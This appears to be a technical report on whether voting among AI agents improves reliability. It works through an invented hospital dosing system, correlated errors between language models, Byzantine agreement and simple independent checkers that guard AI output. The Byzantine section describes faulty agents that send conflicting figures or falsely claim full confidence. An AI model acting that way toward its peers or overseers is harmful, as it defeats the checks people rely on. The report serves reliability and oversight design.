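For example, one dose agent could take the patient's weight from the nurses' notes and another from the hospital's database. Suppose half the patients are emergencies, and the first agent fails on 9 per cent of emergency patients and 1 per cent of the others, while the second has the opposite pattern. Each agent then fails on 5 per cent of patients overall. If their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.09 per cent, of patients, compared with 0.25 per cent if their failures were independent across all patients.

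It is much harder to know beforehand which methods will have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, found that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendation. A designer who gives agents different sources of information has some reason to expect different errors. That reason is weaker when the agents are the same model reading the same summary with different instructions.

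### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

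The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Only about 126 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, against the 2.33 needed to reject independence at 99 per cent confidence.

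About half the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

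Knight and Leveson concluded that these programs did not fail independently, so calculations that assumed independence could overstate reliability. They advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but they did not conclude that it never works.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual development process and inadequate testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare.

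In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Programs with seemingly unrelated faults sometimes failed on the same input. They also noted that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The reply is convincing about independence, but only a controlled comparison could show how much a better development process would reduce joint failures.

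Les Hatton objected in 1997 that voting can be worthwhile even if failures are not independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) examined this argument in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, using Knight and Leveson's data. On average, a single program failed 698 times in a million inputs and a vote of three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been nearly 480-fold. Hatton argued that developers might find it harder to make one program 19 times more reliable than to write three ordinary ones.

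Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable, but the evidence on this is mixed. Across the six sets of operating conditions in the NASA data, voting improved reliability by factors of 2 to 64, and the smallest gain came where the single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that developers cannot assume voting will always be the better investment.

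*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (Pike, 2009) cites a 2001 article in which Lui Sha concluded that a fixed budget is almost always better spent on one program than divided among three. Language models change this calculation because an extra version now costs very little.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

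Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that made no errors on these inputs, so a majority could not have been wrong. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

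These agents wrote programs that then ran as fixed software. Agents that make each decision as it arises could behave differently. How much different models share mistakes is a separate empirical question.

### Comparing answers and stopping

A vote always tries to produce an answer, but a system can instead compare two answers and stop if they differ. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

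Both systems had a *safe state*, a condition in which they could stop without causing serious harm. When a system has a safe state, a disagreement causes a delay or a loss of service, and the main danger is that both programs agree on a wrong answer. The table shows how this applies to the hospital's 200 daily orders when each agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The last column uses the easy and hard records from the earlier example.

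| Orders per day | Independent failures | Easy and hard records |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of three: majority wrong | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Two compared: exactly one wrong, so the system stops | 19 | 13 |
| Two compared: both wrong | 0.5 | 3.4 |

Comparison lets fewer wrong orders through than voting and needs only two agents, but someone has to deal with the stopped orders. Two wrong agents also trigger a stop if their answers differ, so the last row is an upper limit. Comparison offers little protection against the pounds error, which would lead both agents to the same wrong dose.

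Nuclear protection systems use another arrangement, in which separate channels read the plant's data and any one of them can shut the reactor down (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*). With two channels, a necessary shutdown fails to happen only if both miss the danger. Littlewood and Rushby warn that if each channel fails once in a thousand demands, it does not follow that the system fails once in a million. The arrangement also causes more unnecessary shutdowns, since either channel can trigger one by mistake.

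Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working, and the hospital's urgent orders cannot wait. Such a system has to choose an answer or hand control to a backup. This explains part of the dispute over the 1986 experiment. One critic argued that if two of three programs fail with different outputs, the system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that the system has still failed if it produces no result when one is required.

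Comparing outputs can also mislead testers. Some engineers proposed running two programs on large numbers of test cases and treating every agreement as correct, so that they would not have to work out the right answers. If the hospital tested its agents this way on a million simulated patients, it would miss every case in which both agents made the same mistake. The comparison would also miss those cases when the agents were in use.

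### Agents that tell different agents different things

A simple vote needs a trustworthy counter that receives one answer from each agent. Without such a counter, the agents must agree by exchanging messages, and a faulty agent can send "350" to one agent and "770" to another. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this as the problem of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack. *Byzantine fault tolerance* is a group's ability to reach agreement even if some members send arbitrary messages.

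Three agents cannot tolerate one arbitrarily faulty member if they cannot sign their messages. Suppose agent A tells B "350" and tells C "770". B then tells C that A said "350". C cannot tell whether A gave two different figures or B is misreporting what A said. A fourth agent supplies another report to compare. In general, tolerating f arbitrarily faulty members takes at least 3f + 1 agents, so fewer than a third can be faulty. If a trusted component counts the votes, 2f + 1 agents are enough, because a simple majority then suffices.

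Byzantine agreement ensures that the non-faulty agents settle on the same value, but not that the value is right. If all the agents follow the protocol but misread a patient's weight in the same way, they will agree on the wrong dose.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, claim that their method tolerates six bad agents out of seven, far more than the classical limit allows. Each agent has a confidence score and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence. The score comes either from asking the model how confident it is or from a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

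With the probe, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14 to 100 per cent on both mathematics and safety questions when every agent was connected to every other. Asking the models for their confidence worked much less well. On the safety questions, the share rose only from 26 to 30 per cent in the fully connected group, and it fell from 17 to 4 per cent when all messages passed through a bad agent at the centre.

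The classical limit still holds despite these results, because it allows faulty agents to send anything, including a report of complete confidence in a false answer. The probe avoids this problem only if someone trustworthy can read every agent's internal activity, which the classical problem does not allow. The tests also favoured the method, because the researchers chose ten questions for each task that strong models tended to answer correctly and weak models did not. Confidence would be a poorer guide if the strong model were confidently wrong.

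### How a reliability figure can depend on independence

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a company that builds AI agents, propose voting as a way to make business software very reliable. "Six Sigma" is a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system divides a job into small actions, has several agents attempt each one, groups answers of similar meaning and picks from the largest group. It starts with five agents and can call up to thirteen if they disagree.

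The paper reports that voting reduces a 5 per cent error rate to 0.11 per cent with five agents and to 3.4 errors per million with thirteen. According to its appendix, these figures follow directly from the binomial formula, the general version of the three-agent formula above, so they are predictions that assume the agents err independently. For thirteen agents, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not the reported 3.4. By the 3/n rule, direct evidence for 3.4 per million would require nearly 900,000 actions without a failure.

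Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. With probability ρ, all the agents succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent:

- failure rate = (1 − ρ) × independent failure rate + ρ × p

They report correlations of 0.42 for one model, 0.18 when its sampling settings vary, and 0.08 for models from different families. For thirteen agents, their formula gives very different results at these three values.

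| Correlation ρ | Errors per million actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 9,000 |
| 0.42 | 21,000 |
| 1 (same as a single agent) | 50,000 |

At a correlation of 0.08, voting still makes the system about 12 times more reliable than one agent, a useful gain but far smaller than the 14,700-fold improvement that the paper reports. Adding agents would barely help, because the second term accounts for nearly all the remaining errors and does not depend on the number of agents.

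The paper nevertheless states that the system could tolerate a correlation ρ of about 0.99 and still meet the Six Sigma standard. This appears to be an algebraic mistake, because solving the formula for ρ gives a limit of about 0.00005 for thirteen agents. The paper does acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

The published algorithm accepts an answer once 60 per cent of the agents agree, so three matching wrong answers out of five would end the vote before any more agents joined. It also groups answers by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning, so it might count two drug orders that differ only in the dose as the same answer. A hospital would do better to compare the drug, dose and unit exactly.

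## Do different language models fail independently?

Different language models do not fail independently. They tend to get the same inputs wrong, and they often give the same wrong answer. A vote among them can remove a mistake that only one model makes, but it leaves the mistakes that most of them share. Combining different models still works better than asking one model several times. In the one study that measured it, mixed groups of models achieved less than half of the ideal benefit of voting.

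### How often do wrong models agree?

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they may choose the same wrong option or different ones. Matching wrong answers are more dangerous because they can win a vote or pass a check that compares answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted these matches in answers from two public leaderboards.

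| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models matched more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. A shared developer added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8. The link with accuracy is a problem for redundant systems, because their builders would want to combine the most accurate models.

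Buying from two companies does not guarantee two different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Some of the agreement may come from the exams themselves. The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but exam writers deliberately include options that look right. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a shared error, since accurate models would agree on the true answer and be marked wrong. The figures cover only questions that both models missed, so they do not show how often two models miss the same question.

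### How many votes is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap between models' errors into a number of independent votes. The conversion comes from survey statistics. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ:

- variance of the average of n correlated judges = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)φ) / n
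- variance of the average of k independent judges = σ² / k
- setting the two equal gives k = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their average φ was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

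| Judges | Effective votes if φ = 0.391 | Effective votes if φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 for this panel, no matter how many judges are added. Halving the correlation would add more effective votes than adding 91 judges.

The nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Out of 1,000 pairs, all nine were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair. The nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or about one in eleven.

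The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. On three other sets of questions, the panel scored 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points below its best member. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical errors from the votes, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Unlike relying on the best member, however, using a panel doesn't require knowing in advance which judge is best.

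The sentence pairs are a difficult test because people disagree about many of them. The "right" answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those that most divided the annotators. A judge marked wrong may therefore have taken a reasonable minority view. Human disagreement cannot fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed.

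Human annotators were not independent either, but their errors overlapped considerably less than the models' did. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten labels for each pair from the recorded human answers, and these panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The draws for each pair were separate, so the simulated people's errors overlapped only because some pairs were harder or more ambiguous than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for programs.

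### When every model is wrong

An average correlation between pairs of models does not show how often the whole group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β and shows that no method that selects one of the models' answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β, because any selection is wrong when every answer is wrong. Such methods include a vote, a *router*, which chooses a model for each request, and a *cascade*, which asks a cheap model first and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one.

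Chen measured β on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mathematics test covered all 67 models, but the multiple-choice science test covered only 52 and the programming test only 18.

| Task | Questions that every model got wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
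| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The counts are small, so the ranking of mathematics and programming means little. The pools also differ in size, which matters because adding a model can lower β but never raise it. A panel of three of the 67 models would have a β at least as high as the full pool's on the same questions, and probably much higher.

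Comparing the two science rows is more informative, because the written version used questions from the same test with the options removed. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so ten such models would all miss a question only about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). A β near zero on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean only that at least one model in a large pool guessed correctly, and a vote would not identify the correct guess. Five language models graded the written answers, and they may have shared some errors.

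Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how reliable an individual model is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions written for the study. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice items correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on the written answers. The two scales measure different things, but a drug order is much more like a written answer than a choice among four options.

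β is an upper limit, and real systems can fall far below it. On MATH-500 the limit was 94.8 per cent and the best single model scored 83.6 per cent, so a perfect router would have gained about 11 points. To achieve that, the router would have to know which model to believe on each question. Chen tried four routers on an easier mixture of questions with 15 models. The most successful captured 9 per cent of the possible gain, a result that chance could explain. Another, which asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

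### Why correlation between pairs cannot reveal β

Two groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but different values of β. For example, if the invented hospital has three dose agents, their errors across 1,000 orders could be distributed in two ways that illustrate this.

| Number of orders | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is wrong | 50 | 50 |
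| Each pair of agents is wrong together | 10 | 10 |
| All three agents are wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Two or more agents are wrong | 30 | 10 |

The correlation between any two agents is about 0.16 in both patterns, so an engineer who tested the agents in pairs would find no difference between the patterns. But β is zero in pattern A and 1 per cent in pattern B.

Pattern A has the better limit because its three agents never all fail at once. But two of the three are wrong on 30 orders, against 10 in pattern B, so if the two wrong agents give the same dose, the majority is wrong three times as often. Neither the pairwise correlation nor β determines how often a vote fails, so a designer has to measure how often the actual voting rule fails on whole groups of agents.

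Chen also found that forecasts based on pairs of models underestimated how often all 67 models failed on the same question. A standard statistical model that reproduced the average correlation between pairs predicted that this would happen on 2.1 per cent of the MATH-500 questions, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed rate was 5.2 per cent, but because there were only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4 times the first forecast.

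The likely reason is that a few questions defeat every model. Suppose a share π of questions does so, and on the rest each of m models is independently wrong with probability α:

- β = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

If π is 5 per cent and α is 30 per cent, two models are both wrong on 13.6 per cent of questions. With ten models, the second term is almost zero and β is 5.0 per cent, so adding more models makes practically no difference. The forecasts from pairs miss this floor because, in the underlying statistical model, joint failure keeps getting rarer as the group grows. In Chen's data, the forecast was accurate for two models and steadily less accurate for larger groups.

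### Is it better to reduce errors or correlation?

For two models, the rate of joint failure depends on both their error rates and the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as follows, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim:

- both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

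This is Littlewood and Miller's formula with the covariance written as a correlation. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's verdict both from its text and from probes of its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

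The benefit was small partly because these models were often wrong. At error rates near 20 per cent, the first term accounts for about half of the joint errors, and it does not depend on the correlation. Safety-critical components should have much lower error rates, at which the second term accounts for most of the joint errors. The table assumes two equally reliable agents.

| Each agent's error rate | Both wrong if ρ = 0 | Both wrong if ρ = 0.26 | Both wrong if ρ = 0.36 |
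|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |

At a 1 per cent error rate, independence would make joint errors a hundred times rarer than single ones. A correlation of 0.36 reduces that factor to less than three. For very reliable agents, the joint error rate is close to ρ times the single rate, so adding a second agent can reduce the error rate by a factor of at most about 1/ρ. Nobody knows whether the correlations measured among fairly unreliable models would stay the same as the models improved. The correlations might rise if Kim, Garg and colleagues are right about accurate models.

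Shared errors are hard to find because agreement looks the same whether two models are right or wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found one kind that a tester can identify without knowing the truth. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of what two models jointly accepted in their text answers was false, and this test could prove only 2 to 11 per cent. In most of the remaining errors, a model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

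The researchers also trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted by how likely they were to be shared errors. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, the detector ranked the error first 82 per cent of the time on familiar data. On new datasets, this fell to between 64 and 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe trained to recognise true statements did better than the detector on familiar data, at 90 per cent. Examining both models together gave no advantage over using a good probe on one model.

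### One mistake in sixteen programs

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, and their study makes it possible to trace a single shared fault. As described in the previous section, the agents' 48 programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, although having programs vote in groups of three still helped.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the programs shared one pattern of failures and two others shared a second. The breakdown by programming language shows that eight of the 16 were written in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal.

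The Rust programs failed only on two related conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The specification required the smallest circle that contains them, and for a flat triangle the two are very different. Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5):

- The smallest circle that contains them is centred on (2, 0) and has a radius of 2.
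- The circle that passes through all three has a radius of 4.25.
- If the permitted radius is 3, the points fit, but a program with the fault reports that they do not.

The shared pattern affected 419 of the million inputs. A program with this fault has about a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entry test was unlikely to catch it. Two such programs in a group of three outvote the third on all 419 inputs. About a quarter of the 17,296 possible groups contain at least two of the 16 programs with the fault.

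Voting removed nearly all the failures of the one very bad program, but it could not remove the circle mistake from a group in which most members made it. The 10,296 groups with at least two perfect programs always had a correct majority. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 1,548, or 22 per cent, processed the million inputs without a failure.

In this case, using a program from OpenAI's Codex agent would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 it contributed failed on these inputs. Someone choosing an agent beforehand could not have known that, and one geometry-heavy specification is a narrow basis for choosing an agent for other work.

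Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Another fault fits that description well, because the specification left open which of two angles a program should compare. The choice mattered only because the required comparison function rounds its inputs. In such cases, clarifying the specification might help every version at once, which adding versions cannot do.

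### Which kinds of diversity help?

Designers can vary the model, the programming language, the instructions or the randomness with which a model chooses its words. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the first three using 12 models, five languages, three styles of instruction and 224 programming problems. They measured how much of the theoretical benefit a vote achieved:

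- effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of its members)

A vote would score 100 per cent if it did as well as a vote among models that fail independently. Overall, votes of three scored 43 per cent and votes of five scored 44 per cent. The table shows the scores for votes of three.

| What varies | All three programs the same in this respect | Mixed |
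|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most. The choice of models also mattered, since the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59 per cent in votes of three. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair.

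Chen found a similar limit in question answering. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a simple vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, three answers from different models beat three from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points, though on mathematics the advantage was smaller and could have been chance. In many real pools, the models differ widely in accuracy. Manrique and colleagues' 15 models scored between 57.7 and 90.5 per cent on the multiple-choice law questions, so a simple vote would give the weakest as much weight as the strongest.

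Choosing models from different developers does not ensure that they fail independently. Among Kohli's judges, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original panel of nine.

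Changing the instructions did very little in either study. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, the panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Giving the same model three different roles, such as doctor, pharmacist and auditor, may therefore create less diversity than one would expect from their names, although none of these experiments tested roles.

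The two studies of accurate models seem to disagree. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues found that accurate models agreed more. This may be because they measured different things. Kim's group checked whether two wrong models chose the same wrong option. Nogueira's group checked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict, and weaker models shared many elementary faults that stronger models avoided, such as methods too slow for large inputs.

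On ordinary tests, about 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than by chance, compared with 72 per cent on tests at the limits of the permitted inputs. Failures that looked different could also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs used the same mistaken shortcut. A tester who counted patterns would have overestimated how different the programs were.

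In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested programs in pairs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail, as in the nuclear shutdown arrangement. They used three small programming tasks and 14 models, and compared the results with thousands of programs that people wrote before language models were in common use.

Raising the randomness of the output made pairs of model-written programs fail together less often on two of the three tasks, but it also produced fewer usable programs. Mixing programming languages sometimes helped too. On one task, programs paired across C++ and Java failed together far less often than programs paired at random. Changing the language can plausibly remove some faults, because languages handle large numbers differently and offer different libraries. However, Ron and colleagues' agents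 misunderstood the circle condition in all three languages.

Pairing a program written by a person with one written by a model usually worked best. The table shows how many times more often a single program failed than a pair, at two levels of individual reliability. The last row shows the ratio expected if failures were independent.

| Pair | "3n+1" task, single programs fail once in 10,000 | "Factovisors" task, single programs fail once in 100,000 |
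|---|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model-written programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The first task shows why such a pair can work. Each input consists of two numbers. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, human-written programs failed about 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.5 per cent for programs from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 of the possible inputs have a first number larger than the second. Many of the human programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first, which the commercial models rarely did. Littlewood and Miller's theory requires this kind of difference in weaknesses.

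The largest ratios need caution because each depends on a handful of flawed programs. The researchers reached these low failure rates by discarding the least reliable programs until most of those left never failed. In one case, pairing human-written programs with programs from weaker, openly available models gave an improvement ratio of 2.9 million, far more than independence predicts. Almeida and colleagues call this result deceptive because the reliability came almost entirely from the human-written program.

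On the second task, failures were far from independent even in the mixed pairs. The advantage of mixed pairs may also be shrinking. The human programmers in this comparison worked without AI, but if a programmer now writes the second version with a coding assistant, both versions could contain the assistant's mistakes.

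## Why check each agent's output independently?

Nobody can show that a language-model agent is reliable enough for the strictest uses, but engineers can sometimes show that a simple program is reliable enough to check the agent's output. This is a strong reason to use such a program where one exists, and a theorem gives an upper limit on how often the agent and the program can fail together. Every agent in a group may not need its own checker, because a single check at the end can work as well as a check at every stage unless errors become harder to detect along the way, agents act before the final check, or the chain is too long to repeat.

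### The argument and its source

The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Neither testing nor inspection can show that a language-model agent meets the strictest safety targets.
2. An agent's mistake can travel to other agents, which often build on it.
3. Copies of an agent share its faults, and different models share many of them, so agreement among agents is weak evidence that they are right.
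4. Engineers can understand and thoroughly test a checker that is much simpler than the agent, and can sometimes prove it correct.
5. Confidence in the system should therefore come from checkers that are simpler than the agents and work differently.
6. Every agent should have such a checker.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the core of this argument the *dependability perspective*. It means trusting AI components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler systems, called guards. Engineers had earlier used similar methods for off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss AI in general. For groups of agents, this report adds the premise that errors travel between agents and the conclusion that every agent's output should be checked independently.

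One practitioner interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) says, "I don't trust AI at all," and relies instead on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates.

A simple program needs less testing because engineers can understand it. On its own, a run of n hours without a failure gives only an even chance that the program will run for another n hours without failing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95 per cent confident from the program's design that it has no faults, the same run makes another 10n hours without a failure likely. Engineers cannot get comparable confidence from a language model's design.

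### The case for making the model itself trustworthy

In the opposing *trustworthiness perspective*, assurance is meant to come from the model itself, through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Levy and Perl's proposal to certify models statistically is an example.

The best argument against relying on simple checkers is that they often cannot judge what matters. To decide whether an antibiotic suits a patient, a checker has to interpret the patient's notes, which takes about as much understanding as choosing the antibiotic. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in self-driving cars. A checker can use ordinary physics to test whether a manoeuvre is safe, but it usually needs AI to locate pedestrians. If it relies on the car's own perception system and that system misses a pedestrian, the checker can approve a manoeuvre that would hit them.

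A better model, by contrast, can make fewer mistakes of every kind, including those for which nobody wrote a rule. The gains are largest on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around to find the length of task that an agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

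- H = ln s / ln p

An agent that is right on 99 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, the number of steps rises to 693. Both figures are based on the assumption that every step is equally reliable, which the paper finds is not true of real models.

Many uses also need only modest reliability, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that properly designed testing might provide enough assurance for some. The hypothetical hospital could feasibly test whether each version of its agents stays within a limit of one wrong order in 1,000.

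These arguments restrict the dependability perspective to certain tasks, but they don't refute it. Even for a better model, there is no proof of how well it will handle the inputs it gets in use, and testing still cannot show that it meets the strictest targets. Bloomfield and Rushby say that both perspectives are needed and that there is a spectrum between them. For example, a designer could use a simple program to check doses and rely on a well-tested model, or a doctor, for the choice of drug.

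### A theorem about a simple checker

The theorem grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two shutdown systems. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that it had no design faults.

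Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will never fail, however long it runs. For the invented hospital, consider the short program that recalculates each dose from the original record and blocks any order that differs. Let p be the probability that the agents get the dose wrong on a randomly chosen order. Let q be the probability that the program is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one order on which it would fail. The proof has four steps:

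1. A wrong dose gets through only if the agents produce it and the program misses it.
2. A perfect program misses nothing, so a wrong dose can get through only if the program is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect program misses every wrong dose.
4. The probability that a wrong dose gets through is then at most the probability that the agents are wrong and the program is imperfect, which is p × q.

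If the agents get one dose in 100 wrong and the program has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, we would expect at most one order in 10,000 to get through with a wrong dose.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that engineers generally cannot multiply two components' failure rates to find how often both fail, because some inputs are hard for both. But imperfection, meaning that the program contains a fault, is a property of the whole program and is fixed before any order arrives. Learning that the agents failed on a particular order therefore gives no information about whether the program is imperfect, only about that order.

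In the earlier example of easy and hard records, two agents each failed on 5 per cent of orders. Both failed on 1.7 per cent of orders, rather than the 0.25 per cent expected if their failures were independent. If the hospital replaced the second agent with a program that had a 5 per cent chance of being imperfect, the probability of both failing on an order would be at most 0.25 per cent, no matter which records were hard.

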